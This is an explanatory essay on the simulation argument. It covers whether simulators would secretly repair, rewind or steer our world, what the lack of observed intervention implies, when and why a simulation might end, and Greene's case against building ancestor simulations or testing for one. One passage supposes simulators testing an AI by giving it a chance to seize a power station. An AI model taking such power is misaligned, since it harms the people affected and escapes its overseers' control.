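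The two-case reply doesn't help us identify the simulators' motives. In the first case, we learn only that the simulators could run a simulation and did. In the second, nobody is simulating us, so there is no motive to find. To say more, we have to assume that the simulators' world resembles ours. That is reasonable if they are simulating their own past, since they would be copying their own history and physics. It is less safe if they are telling a story, and an AI tester might deliberately give everyone false physics. How far we can trust our evidence about their motives therefore depends on what those motives are.

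Suffering is less vulnerable to this problem than the other observations. To know that we live just before advanced AI, we have to trust historical records and forecasts, any of which the simulators could have invented. But a person in pain knows that it hurts without trusting anything outside their own experience. If they are in a simulation, they also know that it contains real pain. They still can't tell whether the simulators were callous or couldn't have achieved their purpose without it.

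## Would simulators intervene in the world they run?

Simulators who know that someone is in pain could help without stopping the simulation. They could also change the world for reasons unrelated to anyone's welfare. An intervention is any change simulators make to a running simulation beyond computing its ordinary laws, from correcting a telescope reading to speaking from the sky.

| Intervention | Example | Would people inside notice? |
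|---|---|---|
| Repairing an error | Correcting a telescope reading before an astronomer looks at it | No, if the repair comes in time |
| Editing memories | Making a witness forget a car that vanished | Only if another witness or a recording remains |
| Rewinding | Returning to a state saved last Tuesday and running the week again | No |
| Steering events | Giving a general a fever on the morning of a battle | Only as luck |
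| Contacting or rewarding someone | Sending a person a message, or making them rich | A message, yes; wealth would look like luck |
| Rescuing someone | Moving a dying person's mind to another simulation | Not if an ordinary body stays behind |

Some interventions would be unmistakable. Bostrom imagines a window popping up in front of someone with a message that they live in a computer simulation and a link to more information. A person could also be brought up to the simulators' level of reality.

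### Repairs that nobody notices

According to Bostrom, simulators can avoid making a mistake, keep its effects too small to see, or hide it afterwards by editing the brains of the people who saw it. Those brains are part of the simulation, so the simulators can read what a person is thinking and perhaps predict where they are about to look. He compares this to dreaming, where the brain usually keeps us from realising we are asleep even though dreams are full of absurdities.

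The same methods would defeat a deliberate search for signs of a simulation. Physicists have proposed looking for them in the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the early universe. *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, points out that anyone monitoring our world would know about such an experiment years in advance, because newspapers discuss it. The simulators could correct the radiation before the measurement or make the instruments report false data. If they have run thousands of worlds in which people reach this stage, they have probably dealt with the problem before.

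An anomaly that disappears is therefore poor evidence either way. A cosmic-ray experiment called AGASA failed to find an expected upper limit on the energy of the rays, and some physicists proposed new laws of nature to explain the result. A commenter on the online discussion *If we live in a simulation, what does that imply?* recalls that all later experiments did find the limit, so AGASA's result was most likely an error. But physicists would also have seen one strange measurement followed by many normal ones if simulators had noticed a flaw in their cosmic rays and fixed it.

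Simulators can also pause the run while they look for a solution. The people inside would not notice, because their thoughts would stop too. Another commenter in the same discussion says engineers refine a simulation by running a crude version, finding where the crudeness most distorted the result, adding detail there and running it again. A simulator who worked this way would routinely rewind.

Rewinding helps the simulation more than the people in it, who lose more of their lives the further back the simulators go. A commenter on Slate Star Codex notes that rewinding does you little good if the simulators return to a point before you were born. If they return to last week, someone with nearly all your memories carries on, and it is less clear whether you have survived.

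Simulators would have reason to fix errors secretly whatever their motive. One studying history needs consistent evidence, one telling a story wants a convincing setting, and one testing an AI cannot let it find proof that it is in a test. All of them would try to produce a world without visible errors, so seeing no errors does not help us tell them apart.

Not having noticed errors in our world does not show that we are close to base reality either. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* argues that errors should become more common as simulated people run simulations of their own. But worlds far from base reality might be so numerous that they would still make up most of the flawless ones.

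### What each motive predicts

Historians and forecasters have the most to lose by interfering openly, because they want to know what people do, or would have done, in a world that nobody is simulating. If a voice from the sky addressed a simulated Europe in July 1914, historians would learn little from the rest of the run about why the First World War began.

*Our Reality* therefore predicts that a forecaster would use computing power to keep people's beliefs about being simulated the same as they would be in an unsimulated world. The forecaster only has to withhold evidence that unsimulated people could not have had. It does not have to silence everyone who writes about simulations, since unsimulated people would write about them too.

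A historian running a simulation may have a reason to steer it toward events already on record. Suppose the records describe 20 turning points, each equally likely to have gone either way. Only about one run in a million would match all 20 by chance. The historian could run a million histories and keep the one that matches, or run a single history and nudge it 20 times. Nudging takes far less computation, and the people inside would see only a change in the weather or a missed train. But a nudged history can match the records for the wrong reasons, which matters a great deal to someone studying causes and less to someone trying to bring back people who have died.

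A forecaster has no records to match, so every intervention makes the sample less representative. Even so, *Our Reality* suggests that recent progress in computing, AI and biotechnology looks artificially accelerated, which would let the forecaster reach the critical period sooner. This might save decades of computation. But people with less time to think about the dangers might build a different AI, and the forecaster would need to know how much it differed.

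Simulators who run a world for play or storytelling can intervene as much as they like, because changing events may be why they run it. Hanson suggests that descendants who take part in their own simulations may be more likely to play famous people. A storyteller might arrange coincidences, keep a favourite character alive or bring two enemies together.

*Our Reality* argues that our history is evidence against this sort of direction, because historical plotlines break off without a resolution and nothing prevents pandemics or genocides, as a "parental-control" setting might. This is a fair argument against a single author who likes tidy plots, but a weaker one against many players who each pursue their own ends, since a shared game can go on for years without a plot and many popular games are about war.

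Simulators who want to judge people have a reason to wait until after death to reward or punish them. If honest people visibly grew rich and liars fell ill, everyone would soon learn to be honest for the money, and the simulators could no longer tell who was good. Bostrom thinks it conceivable that simulators would reward people for how they behave, perhaps by familiar moral standards. He finds this slightly more credible because the simulators might descend from people who held those standards.

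Hanson advises anyone worried about being judged by a simulator to live a life that the simulator would praise. This requires working out what morality is common among people willing to play God, and he doubts that such people could consistently place much emphasis on humility.

Simulators who are testing an AI have to be even more careful, because an AI that notices a rescue or a warning may start behaving well for the benefit of whoever sent it. They can still arrange the circumstances of the test, for example by giving the AI a chance to seize a power station, as long as the opportunity looks natural. But if they protect the humans from what the AI does next, they will not find out what it would have done. They can help the survivors without spoiling the test only after they have their result.

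Most of these restrictions do not apply to rescuing people at the moment of death. If the simulators copy a dying person's mind into another simulation and leave an ordinary corpse behind, nothing in the original world changes. Simulators who are studying history, making forecasts or testing AIs could do this for everyone who dies and still get accurate results. The rescues take extra computing power, and the simulators have to care enough to provide it.

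### What can we infer from silence?

There is no well-confirmed case of anyone outside our world interfering in it. Many people report apparent cases, but Bostrom is very sceptical of them. Hallucination, faulty memory, misinterpretation and fraud would produce such reports even in an unsimulated world, so the reports hardly change the odds that we live in a simulation.

Noticing no interference is evidence that our simulators, if we have any, do not intervene. This evidence is weaker the more often interference would go unnoticed. Imagine 200 simulated worlds, 100 with simulators who intervene and 100 with simulators who never do. Nobody notices interference in the 100 untouched worlds. If interference also goes unnoticed in one in five of the other worlds, that adds 20 more. Someone who has noticed no interference should then think there is a 20 in 120 chance, or 17%, that their simulators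 intervene. If interference goes unnoticed in nine in ten of those worlds, the chance is 90 in 190, or 47%.

| Chance that interference goes unnoticed | Chance of intervening simulators, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 64% | 2% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% | 5% |
| 90% | 47% | 89% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% | 90% | 10% |

The lack of any observed intervention is strong evidence against simulators who send messages or raise the dead in public, but almost none against those who repair errors, rewind the simulation or change the weather, because we would almost never notice these interventions.

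Rare interference is also hard to rule out. If simulators intervene spectacularly at random, about once every thousand years, there is about an 86% chance that they did nothing in the last 150 years, when cameras and newspapers could have recorded it. Someone who initially gave such simulators a 50% probability should therefore lower it only to 46% after seeing no intervention in that period. There are plenty of miracle stories from earlier centuries, but nobody can check them now. And if the simulators are waiting for a particular event, such as the creation of a superintelligence, the absence of earlier interference is no evidence against them.

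The calculation assumes we are in a simulation, but an unsimulated world would be silent too. Suppose we begin with a 20% chance of being simulated, divided equally between the two types of simulator. Silence lowers that chance to 13% if interference would go unnoticed one time in five, but only to 19% if it would go unnoticed nine times in ten.

### Are untouched worlds more common?

One possible reason to start below even odds that simulators intervene is that superintelligences might run far more undisturbed simulations for research than games. If they simulate 1,000 people in research simulations for every person in a game, only about 0.1% of simulated people live in games, however much the players meddle. This argument assumes that forecasting simulations are as common as Miller and Turchin suppose and that they contain people with full minds.

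A more abstract argument is that untouched worlds are simpler. The universal prior, a rule for assigning probabilities to possible worlds, halves a world's weight for every bit added to the shortest program that generates it. A program with only the laws of physics is shorter than one with the same laws and a list of exceptions. If the exceptions take 100 extra bits to describe, the world with exceptions gets less weight by a factor of about 10^30.

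This argument is weak because intervening simulators also live in a world with laws. Their interventions follow from those laws, just as our computer games follow from ours, so the program that generates their world also produces the exceptions, without a separate list of them. Simplicity may be a reason to expect an outer world with simple laws, but we can't infer from it what the people in that world do with their computers.

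Perhaps advanced civilisations would avoid creating worlds full of arbitrary interference because such worlds make it harder for anyone, including themselves, to trust what they see. But each civilisation would bear only a small part of the harm it caused, and those that didn't care could create such worlds anyway. An AI with poor judgement might do this, or a civilisation that could simulate people long before it was wise enough to consider the consequences.

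Interference also takes attention. A commenter on Slate Star Codex who ran hundreds of thousands of simulations in graduate school, and scrapped most of them, imagines our simulator as a student who starts a batch and looks at the results a day or two later. She might have automatic checks for serious failures, but she would not follow events inside the simulation. But Alexander argues in his post that anyone who can simulate billions of minds can also create minds to watch them, so labour should be almost free. That makes constant monitoring possible, though a simulator who only wants a final total would still have no use for it.

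The best reply to all these arguments is that people enjoy meddling. In *The Sims*, one of the most popular computer games, players direct the lives of a household and can ruin them for fun. Given the power to simulate conscious people, many humans would probably do something similar.

But one simulated world of 8 billion people has the same population as 1.6 billion households of five. Many of today's games are also set in worlds with orcs, elves and magic, unlike ours. Our world looks more like a research simulation, or a game whose players value realism and interfere discreetly.

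### A letter to the simulator

In July 2025, Miller and Turchin wrote an open letter asking the paperclip maximizer that they think runs our world to intervene in it. They ask it to keep the simulation going and to improve human intelligence and knowledge as far as it considers safe. They would also welcome a discreet but unmistakable sign, such as a large boost to their own wealth, health or cognition. If the simulator decides to end the simulation anyway, they ask it first to reveal its goals, explain the wider universe and make humans intelligent enough to argue their case.

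They do not expect to change what the simulator wants, so they try to show that humans could be useful to it. Even a superintelligence might have blind spots, and they cite research in which one or two meaningless stones made a superhuman Go program blunder. Humans with improved minds could look for similar weaknesses in the simulator's plans, or act as negotiating partners while it practised diplomacy for its meetings with aliens.

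These services could appeal to an observing simulator, but it would not need them from every simulated humanity. One improved humanity could look for blind spots, and a few thousand might provide all the variety the simulator wanted. If it runs a trillion simulations of humans, these services would justify keeping only a few thousand of them.

Miller and Turchin say that continuing our world would take negligible resources because the simulator has already invested in it. But the next 150 years would take about as much computation as the last 150, and more if everyone became smarter. With the same total computation, a simulator that extended every 150-year run by another 150 years could do only about half as many runs. Extending one run in a million would add about a millionth to the total computation.

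Their argument from acausal trade applies to every run. Somewhere, humans may have built an aligned AI, and they might make some paperclips in return if they predicted that the simulator would treat its simulated humans well. The offer has value only if those humans exist, care about simulated strangers and can predict what the simulator will do. Miller and Turchin add that the simulator might one day meet aligned alien AIs that judge it by how it treated species like ours. This reason is more ordinary because the simulator expects such meetings anyway, but the simulator would have to convince the aliens that its account of the past was true.

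One reader objects that any help must be too minor to affect what the simulation is meant to find out. The simulator could therefore help only in "dark corners" that journalists and scientists never document and powerful people never read about. The reader asks whether the people seeking help would be willing to live there, or to give up their blessings whenever they left.

The objection is a particular problem for the request for a sign. Miller and Turchin write about AI for people who work on it, and *Our Reality* predicts that people who influence AI will be the last to notice a real glitch. By their own theory, they are among the people least likely to receive a private miracle. A sign discreet enough to be safe may also fail to convince them, because it could pass for luck. Among 8 billion people, a one-in-a-million stroke of luck happens to about 8,000.

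To answer the larger request without spoiling its forecast, the simulator could save a copy of our world, finish the original run without interfering, and improve the people in the copy. This would satisfy the objection about dark corners, but the people who made the request in the original run would never know it had been answered.

Another reader doubts that the letter makes any difference, because a superintelligence able to simulate aliens would already have thought of everything in it. Miller and Turchin reply that the simulator is running trillions upon trillions of simulations and ignoring nearly all the details, so a letter slightly raises the odds that it learns of these arguments. But a simulator that ignores nearly all the details would miss the letter too, unless something made it look. The letter might be more useful as evidence of how willing humans are to cooperate.

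### Simulators who may be watched themselves

Miller and Turchin also remind the simulator that it could be in a simulation itself, where someone may judge it by how it treats the conscious people it simulates. Bostrom made an earlier version of this argument in his 2003 paper, which a commenter on Slate Star Codex quotes. If nobody can be sure of living in base reality, everybody has to consider that their simulators might reward or punish them, perhaps on moral grounds. Even people in base reality have this reason to behave well, because they cannot know that they are there. Bostrom suggests that the result might be a universal ethical imperative that it would be in everyone's interest to obey.

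Even a weak incentive can justify help that takes few resources. Suppose a simulator thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will reward its kindness by doubling its resources. It should then be willing to use up to a thousandth of its resources on being kind. Muting the worst pain, or giving the dead another life, might require much less than that.

This reason for kindness weakens if the simulator is equally worried that its watchers would punish it for being kind. Another commenter on Slate Star Codex compares this to having a God without revelation, since nobody has told the simulator what its watchers consider good. Kindness still seems a better guess than cruelty, because anyone who might be simulated would be better off under a general custom of treating simulated people well than under one of tormenting them.

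A more serious difficulty is that the watchers may not care how the simulator treats us. If they are forecasters, they might record it and do nothing, for the same reasons that a forecaster would leave us alone. Bostrom's imperative also depends on what everyone expects. If simulators at every level expect kindness to be rewarded, each has a reason to be kind and to reward kindness in others. If they all expect indifference, none has that reason, so their expectation is correct. Either pattern could sustain itself, and we don't know which one a simulator would be in.

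A simulator who fears being watched could also decide not to create any conscious people, for the reasons given in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*. That fear might therefore reduce the number of simulated people more than it improves their treatment.

Simulators who want to be kind would probably choose help that leaves their results intact, such as giving people another life after death. But they could provide that help only as long as their own world allowed it. *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* argues that if we are simulated, our existence may depend on contingencies that are hard to assess and beyond our control. The same would apply to simulators who are themselves simulated, so any afterlife they promised would depend on someone else's computer.

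## When would simulators end the simulation?

Simulators who never interfere in a world still have to decide how long to run it. They might stop because the simulation takes too much computing power, has answered their question or no longer interests them, or because the people inside have found out that they are simulated. Turchin and colleagues rank ten possible reasons by probability, with an overloaded computer first and accidents, such as a power cut in the simulators' world, lower down. They think that if we are in a simulation, it will probably end within tens to hundreds of years.

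### Simulations inside simulations

The simulators' computer has to do the work of every computer inside the simulation. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) calculates how much computation is needed for a simulation that adds detail only where people use it. If each person uses computers with R times the processing power of a human brain, simulating those computers takes R times as much computation as simulating the person.

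R is probably still small for us. Turchin and colleagues estimate that the Bitcoin network performed around 10^23 operations per second in 2019, and point out that a simulator could not easily approximate these operations. On Bostrom's estimates, simulating the brains of 8 billion people takes between 8 × 10^23 and 8 × 10^26 operations per second. Bitcoin would add about an eighth to the low figure and one part in 8,000 to the high one.

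R would become enormous if we started simulating people ourselves. Suppose a civilisation simulates 1,000 histories, and the people in each history later simulate 1,000 more. The original computer would then have to run a million extra histories, and a billion more if the people in those did the same. Jenkins illustrates the problem with the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that a computer made from every elementary particle in the universe would hold 10^92 bits. If every civilisation ran a million simulations, then after 16 generations there would be 10,000 times as many simulations as bits.

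No finite computer can support this for long, because each level has less computing power than the one above. In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020), each civilisation divides its computing power among the simulations it runs, until the people at the last level cannot simulate anyone conscious. A planet-sized computer that performs 10^42 operations per second could give 10^39 to each of 1,000 worlds, and each of those could give 10^36 to each of 1,000 worlds of its own. Five levels down, each world would have 10^27, barely enough to simulate 8 billion people in real time on Bostrom's high estimate.

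The simulators could add levels by running the simulation slowly, which the people inside would not notice. But the total computation would stay the same, and the simulators would wait longer for their results.

In 2003 Bostrom suggested that simulating even one technologically mature civilisation might take too much computing power. If so, we should expect our simulators to end the simulation when we are about to reach that stage. In his 2025 FAQ, Bostrom adds that they could instead prevent us from using so much computing power. He concludes that, unless base reality allows infinite computation, most civilisations may be "leaf nodes" on the tree of simulations, meaning that they are simulated but never run genuine simulations of their own.

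If every civilisation that runs simulations runs 1,000 of them, then at least 99.9% of simulated civilisations are leaf nodes, which run none, however many levels the tree has. But being in a leaf node doesn't mean that somebody will switch off our world. A civilisation could be a leaf node because it destroyed itself, chose not to run simulations or never had the computing power, or because its simulators showed it forged results whenever it tried.

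A world several levels down also depends on every computer above it. If each of five computers has a 1% chance of stopping in any year of our time, our world has about a 5% chance of stopping that year. Turchin and colleagues suggest that people far down might still have a long time left after a shutdown begins, because simulations often run faster than the world outside. If each level runs 1,000 times faster than the one above, the millisecond that a computer takes to shut down would last about 30 years four levels below. They imagine that the stars might disappear first. But running a world faster takes more computing power per second, and the lower levels have the least available.

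### Ending the run without ending the people

Bostrom points out that ending a simulated civilisation would not necessarily end the lives of the individuals in it. The simulators could move the people to another simulation, or store them and resume their lives later.

Simulating an afterlife would take little computation compared with running nested simulations. Simulating 8 billion people for another century would take about 2.5 × 10^36 operations on Bostrom's high estimate, or 2.5 millionths of a second on a planet-sized computer. A simulator with a trillion such worlds would need about a month. Simulators who stop a run to save computing power could therefore keep the people and leave out the computers that run nested simulations. Turchin and colleagues suggest that they could save more by running the afterlife slowly.

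Some motives would make the end of the simulation fairly harmless. Simulators who want to resurrect the dead would keep everyone they had recovered. If one of us is a player who has forgotten the outside world, the end would be like waking from a dream. Turchin and colleagues also consider what happens if ten simulations contain exact copies of the same person and nine of them stop. One copy carries on, but whether the person has survived in all ten cases depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

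Greene is reluctant to rely on any of this. He accepts that the prospect of moving to a paradise would change how we should think about termination, but he says people's moral beliefs differ too widely for us to predict those of our simulators. For now, he considers the idea similar to "speculative theology".

He also discusses the suggestion that the end of a simulation would be less bad than the destruction of base reality, because conscious life would continue outside it. He replies that conscious life would probably continue elsewhere in the universe if an unsimulated Earth were destroyed, and that few people find this very comforting.

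### When the simulators have their answer

A researcher studying the causes of the First World War has no reason to simulate the 23rd century. Miller and Turchin likewise expect a simulator forecasting rival AIs to end the simulation once humans have settled which superintelligence they will build, if any. A simulator testing an AI would continue longer, to see how the AI uses its power.

A simulation about the origin of AI might start to need too much computing power just as it produced its result, which would give the simulators two reasons to stop. Turchin and colleagues expect a new superintelligence to start running its own simulations, including simulations of how AIs like itself arise.

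Turchin and colleagues also estimate how long we have left without assuming anything about the simulators' purpose. They use a version of the doomsday argument, which treats the present as a random moment in the simulation's history. On that assumption, there is an even chance that the simulation is more than half over. If it started in 1900, it has run for 126 years, so it has an even chance of ending by 2152.

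This is a very rough estimate. The same reasoning gives a 95% chance that the simulation will end between about 3 and 5,000 years from now. If the simulation started 5,000 years ago, the date by which it has an even chance of ending moves from 2152 to about 7000. If we think our simulators are interested in the creation of AI, we should estimate how close we are to that event rather than treat the present as a random moment.

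### Losing interest

Simulators who run a world for fun might stop at any time. Hanson returns to his example of a simulated party that someone from the future attends. If the simulation ends when this visitor gets bored, the other guests should make sure everyone has a good time. They should also discourage the visitor from leaving, in case that ends the simulation too, and they have little reason to save for retirement.

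We don't know that we are at such a party, but Hanson argues that the possibility should still affect our decisions a little. If few simulations last through all of human history, our world is more likely to end soon if it is simulated than if it is not. He concludes that, all else equal, we should care less about the future and "live more for today". He also suggests that we try to be entertaining, take part in important events, and perhaps try to keep an especially interesting event going, in case the simulation ends soon after it does.

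How much this should change our behaviour depends on how likely the simulation is to end soon. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that they are in a simulation and that, if they are, it has a 1% chance of ending each year. The chance that it ends within 30 years is then about 5%. That is a reason to save slightly less for retirement, but not to spend everything now. Bostrom thinks Hanson's considerations may be sound but are quite weak, and that other considerations partly cancel them out. He advises doing roughly what we should do anyway, including brushing our teeth and being kind to people and animals.

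It is also hard to know what would keep the simulators watching. Hanson suggests being dramatic, because drama has appealed to people in many cultures. But if the simulators are researchers, a dramatic change in behaviour might make the simulation less useful to them.

### Should people work for the near or the distant future?

Hanson's advice is mostly about how people should run their own lives. Brian Tomasik's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) applies similar reasoning to charity. Some altruists think their actions matter almost entirely because of their effects on the next few billion years, when there could be vastly more conscious beings than today. Those years won't happen if we are in a simulation that ends soon.

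Work that helps people or animals now does some good whether we are simulated or not. And if there are many simulated copies of us who make the same decisions, it does good many times over. Tomasik compares the value of long-term work, L, with that of short-term work, S:

**L/S = (T × D) / (E/N + F)**

- **T** is how much more it matters to influence a given amount of future experience than the same amount of present experience, for instance because future minds might have more intense feelings.
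- **D** is a discount for how much harder it is to affect the distant future reliably.
- **E** is the total amount of conscious experience on Earth over the next century or two.
- **N** is the average amount of experience that a civilisation's computers will produce in the distant future.
- **F** is the fraction of that future experience that takes place in detailed simulations of planets whose inhabitants are almost ready to colonise space.

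The formula comes from comparing original planets with simulated ones. For each original planet, which contains an amount of experience E, there are simulated planets that contain N × F in total. The chance of being on an original planet is therefore E / (E + N × F). Long-term work is worth N × T × D on an original planet, and Tomasik assumes that it is worth nothing in a simulation. Short-term work is worth E in either case. Multiplying N × T × D by the chance of being on an original planet gives the expected value of long-term work, and dividing that by E gives the formula.

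Tomasik works through one case with rough guesses:

- **T = 10,000.** Even if only 0.01% of future experience is 100 million times as intense as ours, the average is about 10,000 times as intense.
- **D = 1/1,000.** It is about ten times harder to tell whether long-term work will do more good than harm, and later generations may undo most of what we achieve.
- **F = 1/1,000,000.** Perhaps one ten-thousandth of future experience takes place in simulations of the past, and 1% of those simulations cover a period like ours.

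E/N is negligible here, perhaps less than 10^-30, so L/S is 10,000 × 1/1,000 ÷ 1/1,000,000, or 10 million. Long-term work is still far more valuable than short-term work, but the ratio would be 10^31 if nobody ran simulations of people like us and E/N were 10^-30. A larger future wouldn't restore that higher ratio, because it would also contain more of these simulations.

Tomasik is very unsure about F, which he says could be close to 1 or less than 10^-15. With his values for T and D, L/S would then range from about 10 to 10^16, so long-term work would always be more valuable. Short-term work is more valuable only if F is greater than T × D. For example, if future experience matters no more than ours (T = 1), D is one in ten million, and F is one in a million, short-term work is ten times as valuable.

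One objection is that we might not be in a simulation, in which case long-term work would be so valuable that it should decide the matter. Suppose someone is 99% sure that nobody runs such simulations. If they consider only their own case, they will conclude that they are almost certainly on an original planet, and the ratio stays near 10^31. Tomasik replies that they should consider all their copies at once, because their copies will make the same decision. The 1% chance that there are vast numbers of copies then accounts for nearly all the expected value of short-term work, and the ratio falls to about a billion. The argument therefore depends heavily on this way of making decisions, which many philosophers would dispute.

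Tomasik's argument also requires most simulations of our period to be short. He expects this because the same computing power can run many short simulations or one long one. Similarly, many computer processes and companies end quickly, and a few last. But even in a short simulation, long-term work such as helping people become wiser or kinder could still matter if the simulators kept the people afterwards and put them in another world.

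Tomasik's own example of short-term work, reducing wild animals' suffering by reducing their numbers, has a further problem. If there are fewer animals to simulate, the simulators might use the spare computing power to run more worlds that also contain animals. This is less likely if the simulators are researchers who need only a fixed number of runs.

### Greene's argument against building simulations

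In his 2020 paper, Greene argues that a civilisation that builds ancestor simulations risks ending its own world. He asks readers to imagine using a computer to simulate themselves working at that computer. The simulated computer has to run the same program, which contains another simulated computer, and so on, so the program never finishes. Greene calls this the hanging problem. Programmers today usually stop and restart a program that gets stuck.

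Instead of ending the simulation, simulators could change it by making the computers inside it fail or by making people lose interest in simulations. But simulators studying how history might have gone would then face what Greene calls a relevance problem. If they alter the laws of physics or human psychology, they can no longer learn from the results how real people would have behaved, so ending the simulation might be their simplest option.

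He explores the consequences with a story about Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her own past, with small variations. The people inside cannot tell that they are simulated. To prevent an endless nesting of simulations, the program terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run the program herself. Margaret would love to see the results, but she realises that she might be one of the simulated Margarets.

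Greene gives running the program a value of 1 if she is the original Margaret and −1 if she is simulated. Not running it is worth 0 in either case. Two theories of rational choice treat her decision differently:

- **Evidential decision theory** judges an action by what is likely to be true if she does it. The original Margaret has the same reasons as the simulated ones, so if this Margaret runs the program, the original probably did too. She is then almost certainly one of the millions of copies. Running the program is worth nearly −1, so she should not do it.
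- **Causal decision theory** considers only what her action would bring about. If she thinks there is less than a 50% chance that running the program would end her world, she should run it. But the more inclined she is to run it, the more likely it seems that she is simulated and that running it would be fatal. The more inclined she is to refuse, the safer it seems. Some causal decision theorists think she can never settle on an answer.

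If Margaret expects to refuse to run the program for reasons the original Margaret would share, she can conclude that nobody ran it and that she is not simulated. She also has little reason to write a program she will never use. Greene suggests that the same may be true of civilisations. If they reason like Margaret, we should believe that we live in base reality and should not build ancestor simulations.

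Margaret knows the rule that would end her world, but we can only guess at ours. Greene replies that we don't need to be certain. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider, a safety group concluded that its collisions posed no threat. Greene argues that if the group had found even a 0.001% chance of disaster, only extreme benefits would have justified continuing the research. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.001% chance of killing everyone amounts to 80,000 expected deaths.

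We might try to reduce the risk by running only a few simulations and allowing none inside them. But Greene says such a rule would be evidence that our own simulators have the same one. If we allowed a certain number of levels of simulation, we would have to consider that we might be on the last level our simulators allow.

Greene says his argument doesn't count against every technology that uses a lot of computing power. He reasons that even a huge computer proving theorems needs a limited and predictable amount, while simulations within simulations keep multiplying unless somebody stops them.

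The comparison with Margaret is weakest where it assumes that our simulators reason as we do. Margaret is a copy of the person who wrote the program, so her choice is good evidence of what that person did, but our choice is much weaker evidence about an alien or an AI. Turchin and colleagues add that in an infinite universe some simulators would accept the risk and go ahead. In that case, our refusal would not show that we are outside a simulation, though it might still keep us safe.

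Greene also assumes, as Bostrom did in 2001, that people who are about to run ancestor simulations should conclude that they are already in one. If Thomas is right to reject this assumption, our civilisation might face less risk than Margaret, though it would still face some if it was already simulated.

### Greene's argument against testing for a simulation

Greene's other argument is about experiments that physicists could do much sooner. In 2012, physicists led by Martin Savage suggested that if the simulators compute space as a grid of points, the grid might affect how high-energy cosmic rays behave. Turchin and colleagues describe another test, in which a researcher looked at errors in computer memory caused by radiation. If radiation in the simulators' world were causing the errors, moving a computer within our world should make no difference. The researcher put a computer in an underground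 bunker, and the error rate fell significantly, which suggests that the radiation comes from our world.

Greene compares such tests to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. A player learns only a little if the gun doesn't fire, and dies if it does. Similarly, an experiment that finds nothing unusual proves very little, because simulators could have made the world look normal. Clear evidence of a simulation would be much more informative, but it might cause the simulators to end the simulation.

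Simulators might end a simulation if the people in it discovered that they were simulated, because nobody in an unsimulated world could make that discovery. If the discovery changed the course of history, the simulation would no longer show researchers what would have happened in a world like theirs. If an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing a simulation, and there is a 10% chance that the simulators then end it and kill all 8 billion people in it, the expected number of deaths is 800. Greene doubts that scientists would accept a comparable risk in an ordinary laboratory just to satisfy their curiosity.

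Greene denies that his argument is a version of Pascal's wager, which holds that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. His argument requires only a very large but finite loss and a probability that people can argue about.

### Would the simulators mind if we found out?

Simulators might want to know what happens when people discover that they are simulated, especially if the simulators suspect that they are simulated themselves. If there are ten levels of simulation and we are equally likely to be on any of them, there is a 10% chance that our simulators live in base reality. Simulators might even end worlds whose inhabitants seem unlikely to make the discovery. But they could study the discovery in some worlds and still want people in the others not to find out.

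The discovery might also have little effect on what most researchers want to study. Greene himself says that people in a simulation really do have hands, and that finding out what the hands are made of would not change that. There would still be wars, pandemics and rent to pay. Many people already believe that somebody created the world, and they still go to work. Someone studying how wars affect political systems might therefore get much the same results. Someone forecasting AI has more reason to worry, because the few people who build a superintelligence might design it differently if they thought somebody was watching.

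Even a discovery that did change history could be useful. Physicists in an unsimulated world might misread an instrument and convince everyone that they were simulated. To learn what would happen next, researchers could watch a simulated world in which people made the discovery correctly, since people would probably react the same way in both cases. This helps only researchers who want to know about that mistake. For researchers studying the causes of a war, the discovery would still be an unwanted event in the history.

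The experiment could also crash the simulation by accident. Unless the programmers were careless, there is no obvious reason why it would be more likely to do so than other physics experiments. If we avoid it because of even a tiny risk, we also have to consider other remote possibilities, such as simulators who will end our world if we don't investigate. These risks cancel out only if they are about equally likely, which nobody has shown. Waiting also has the advantage that we can still do the experiment later.

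On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander argues that simulators competent enough to notice that we had discovered the simulation would have foreseen the experiment and faked its result. He adds that questions about simulations are probably part of every advanced civilisation's culture, including the simulators' own, so ending a world whenever its people raised them would be like panicking when people invented science or religion.

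Faking a result also largely avoids Greene's relevance problem. Simulators would spoil a study of history if they changed human psychology so that nobody wanted to build simulations, but changing one cosmic-ray reading to what physicists would have seen in an unsimulated world makes the history more accurate. Alexander takes the risk from computing demands more seriously, but he thinks that by the time it matters we will have superintelligences to advise us.

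Bostrom agrees with Greene that if an experiment could settle the question, we should probably not run it. But he doubts that we could design one whose result the simulators could not fake. He also thinks it unlikely that superintelligent simulators would use a crude grid, since human physicists already have techniques that avoid the effects Savage's group proposed to look for. He compares trying to hack the simulation to smashing two rocks together in the hope of causing a nuclear explosion, which is foolish because it can't work and would be more foolish if it could.

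Philosophical arguments about simulation don't carry the same risk as experiments. People in base reality can read Bostrom's paper and reach the same conclusions, so a simulated world where people do this has not departed from an unsimulated one. But an experiment could produce a result that people in base reality would never see.

Hanson suggested in 2001 that if simulators tend to end worlds in which too many people become confident that they are simulated, we might want to keep that many people from becoming confident. But he added that if many people in the simulators' own past thought they were probably in a simulation, a similar number in our world should cause no trouble, and too few might be a problem.

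In 2019, Turchin and colleagues noted that people had discussed the simulation argument for about 20 years without anything happening. They consider this weak evidence that the discussion is safe, because nobody in a world that ended would be left to report it.

### Which of Greene's premises depend on the simulators' motive?

Some of Greene's premises hold regardless of what the simulators want. A finite computer cannot support endless levels of simulation, and a normal experimental result cannot prove that we live in base reality. Whether the simulators could fake an abnormal result depends on their ability.

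But whether simulators would end the simulation under these premises depends heavily on their motive. Greene's main case is a researcher studying how history could have gone. Simulators with other purposes might respond differently.

| Purpose of the simulation | If we start running our own simulations | If we discover that we are simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Studying how history could have gone | Termination is plausible, because changing people or physics would spoil the results | Termination is plausible if the discovery affects what they are studying |
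| Forecasting rival AIs | The run may already have ended | The forecast is spoiled if the discovery affects the people building AI |
| Stories and games | The simulators can change the rules or the plot | It might be a good twist, or it might ruin the game |
| Bringing back the dead | The simulators can move everyone to another world | It matters if it changes who the people become |
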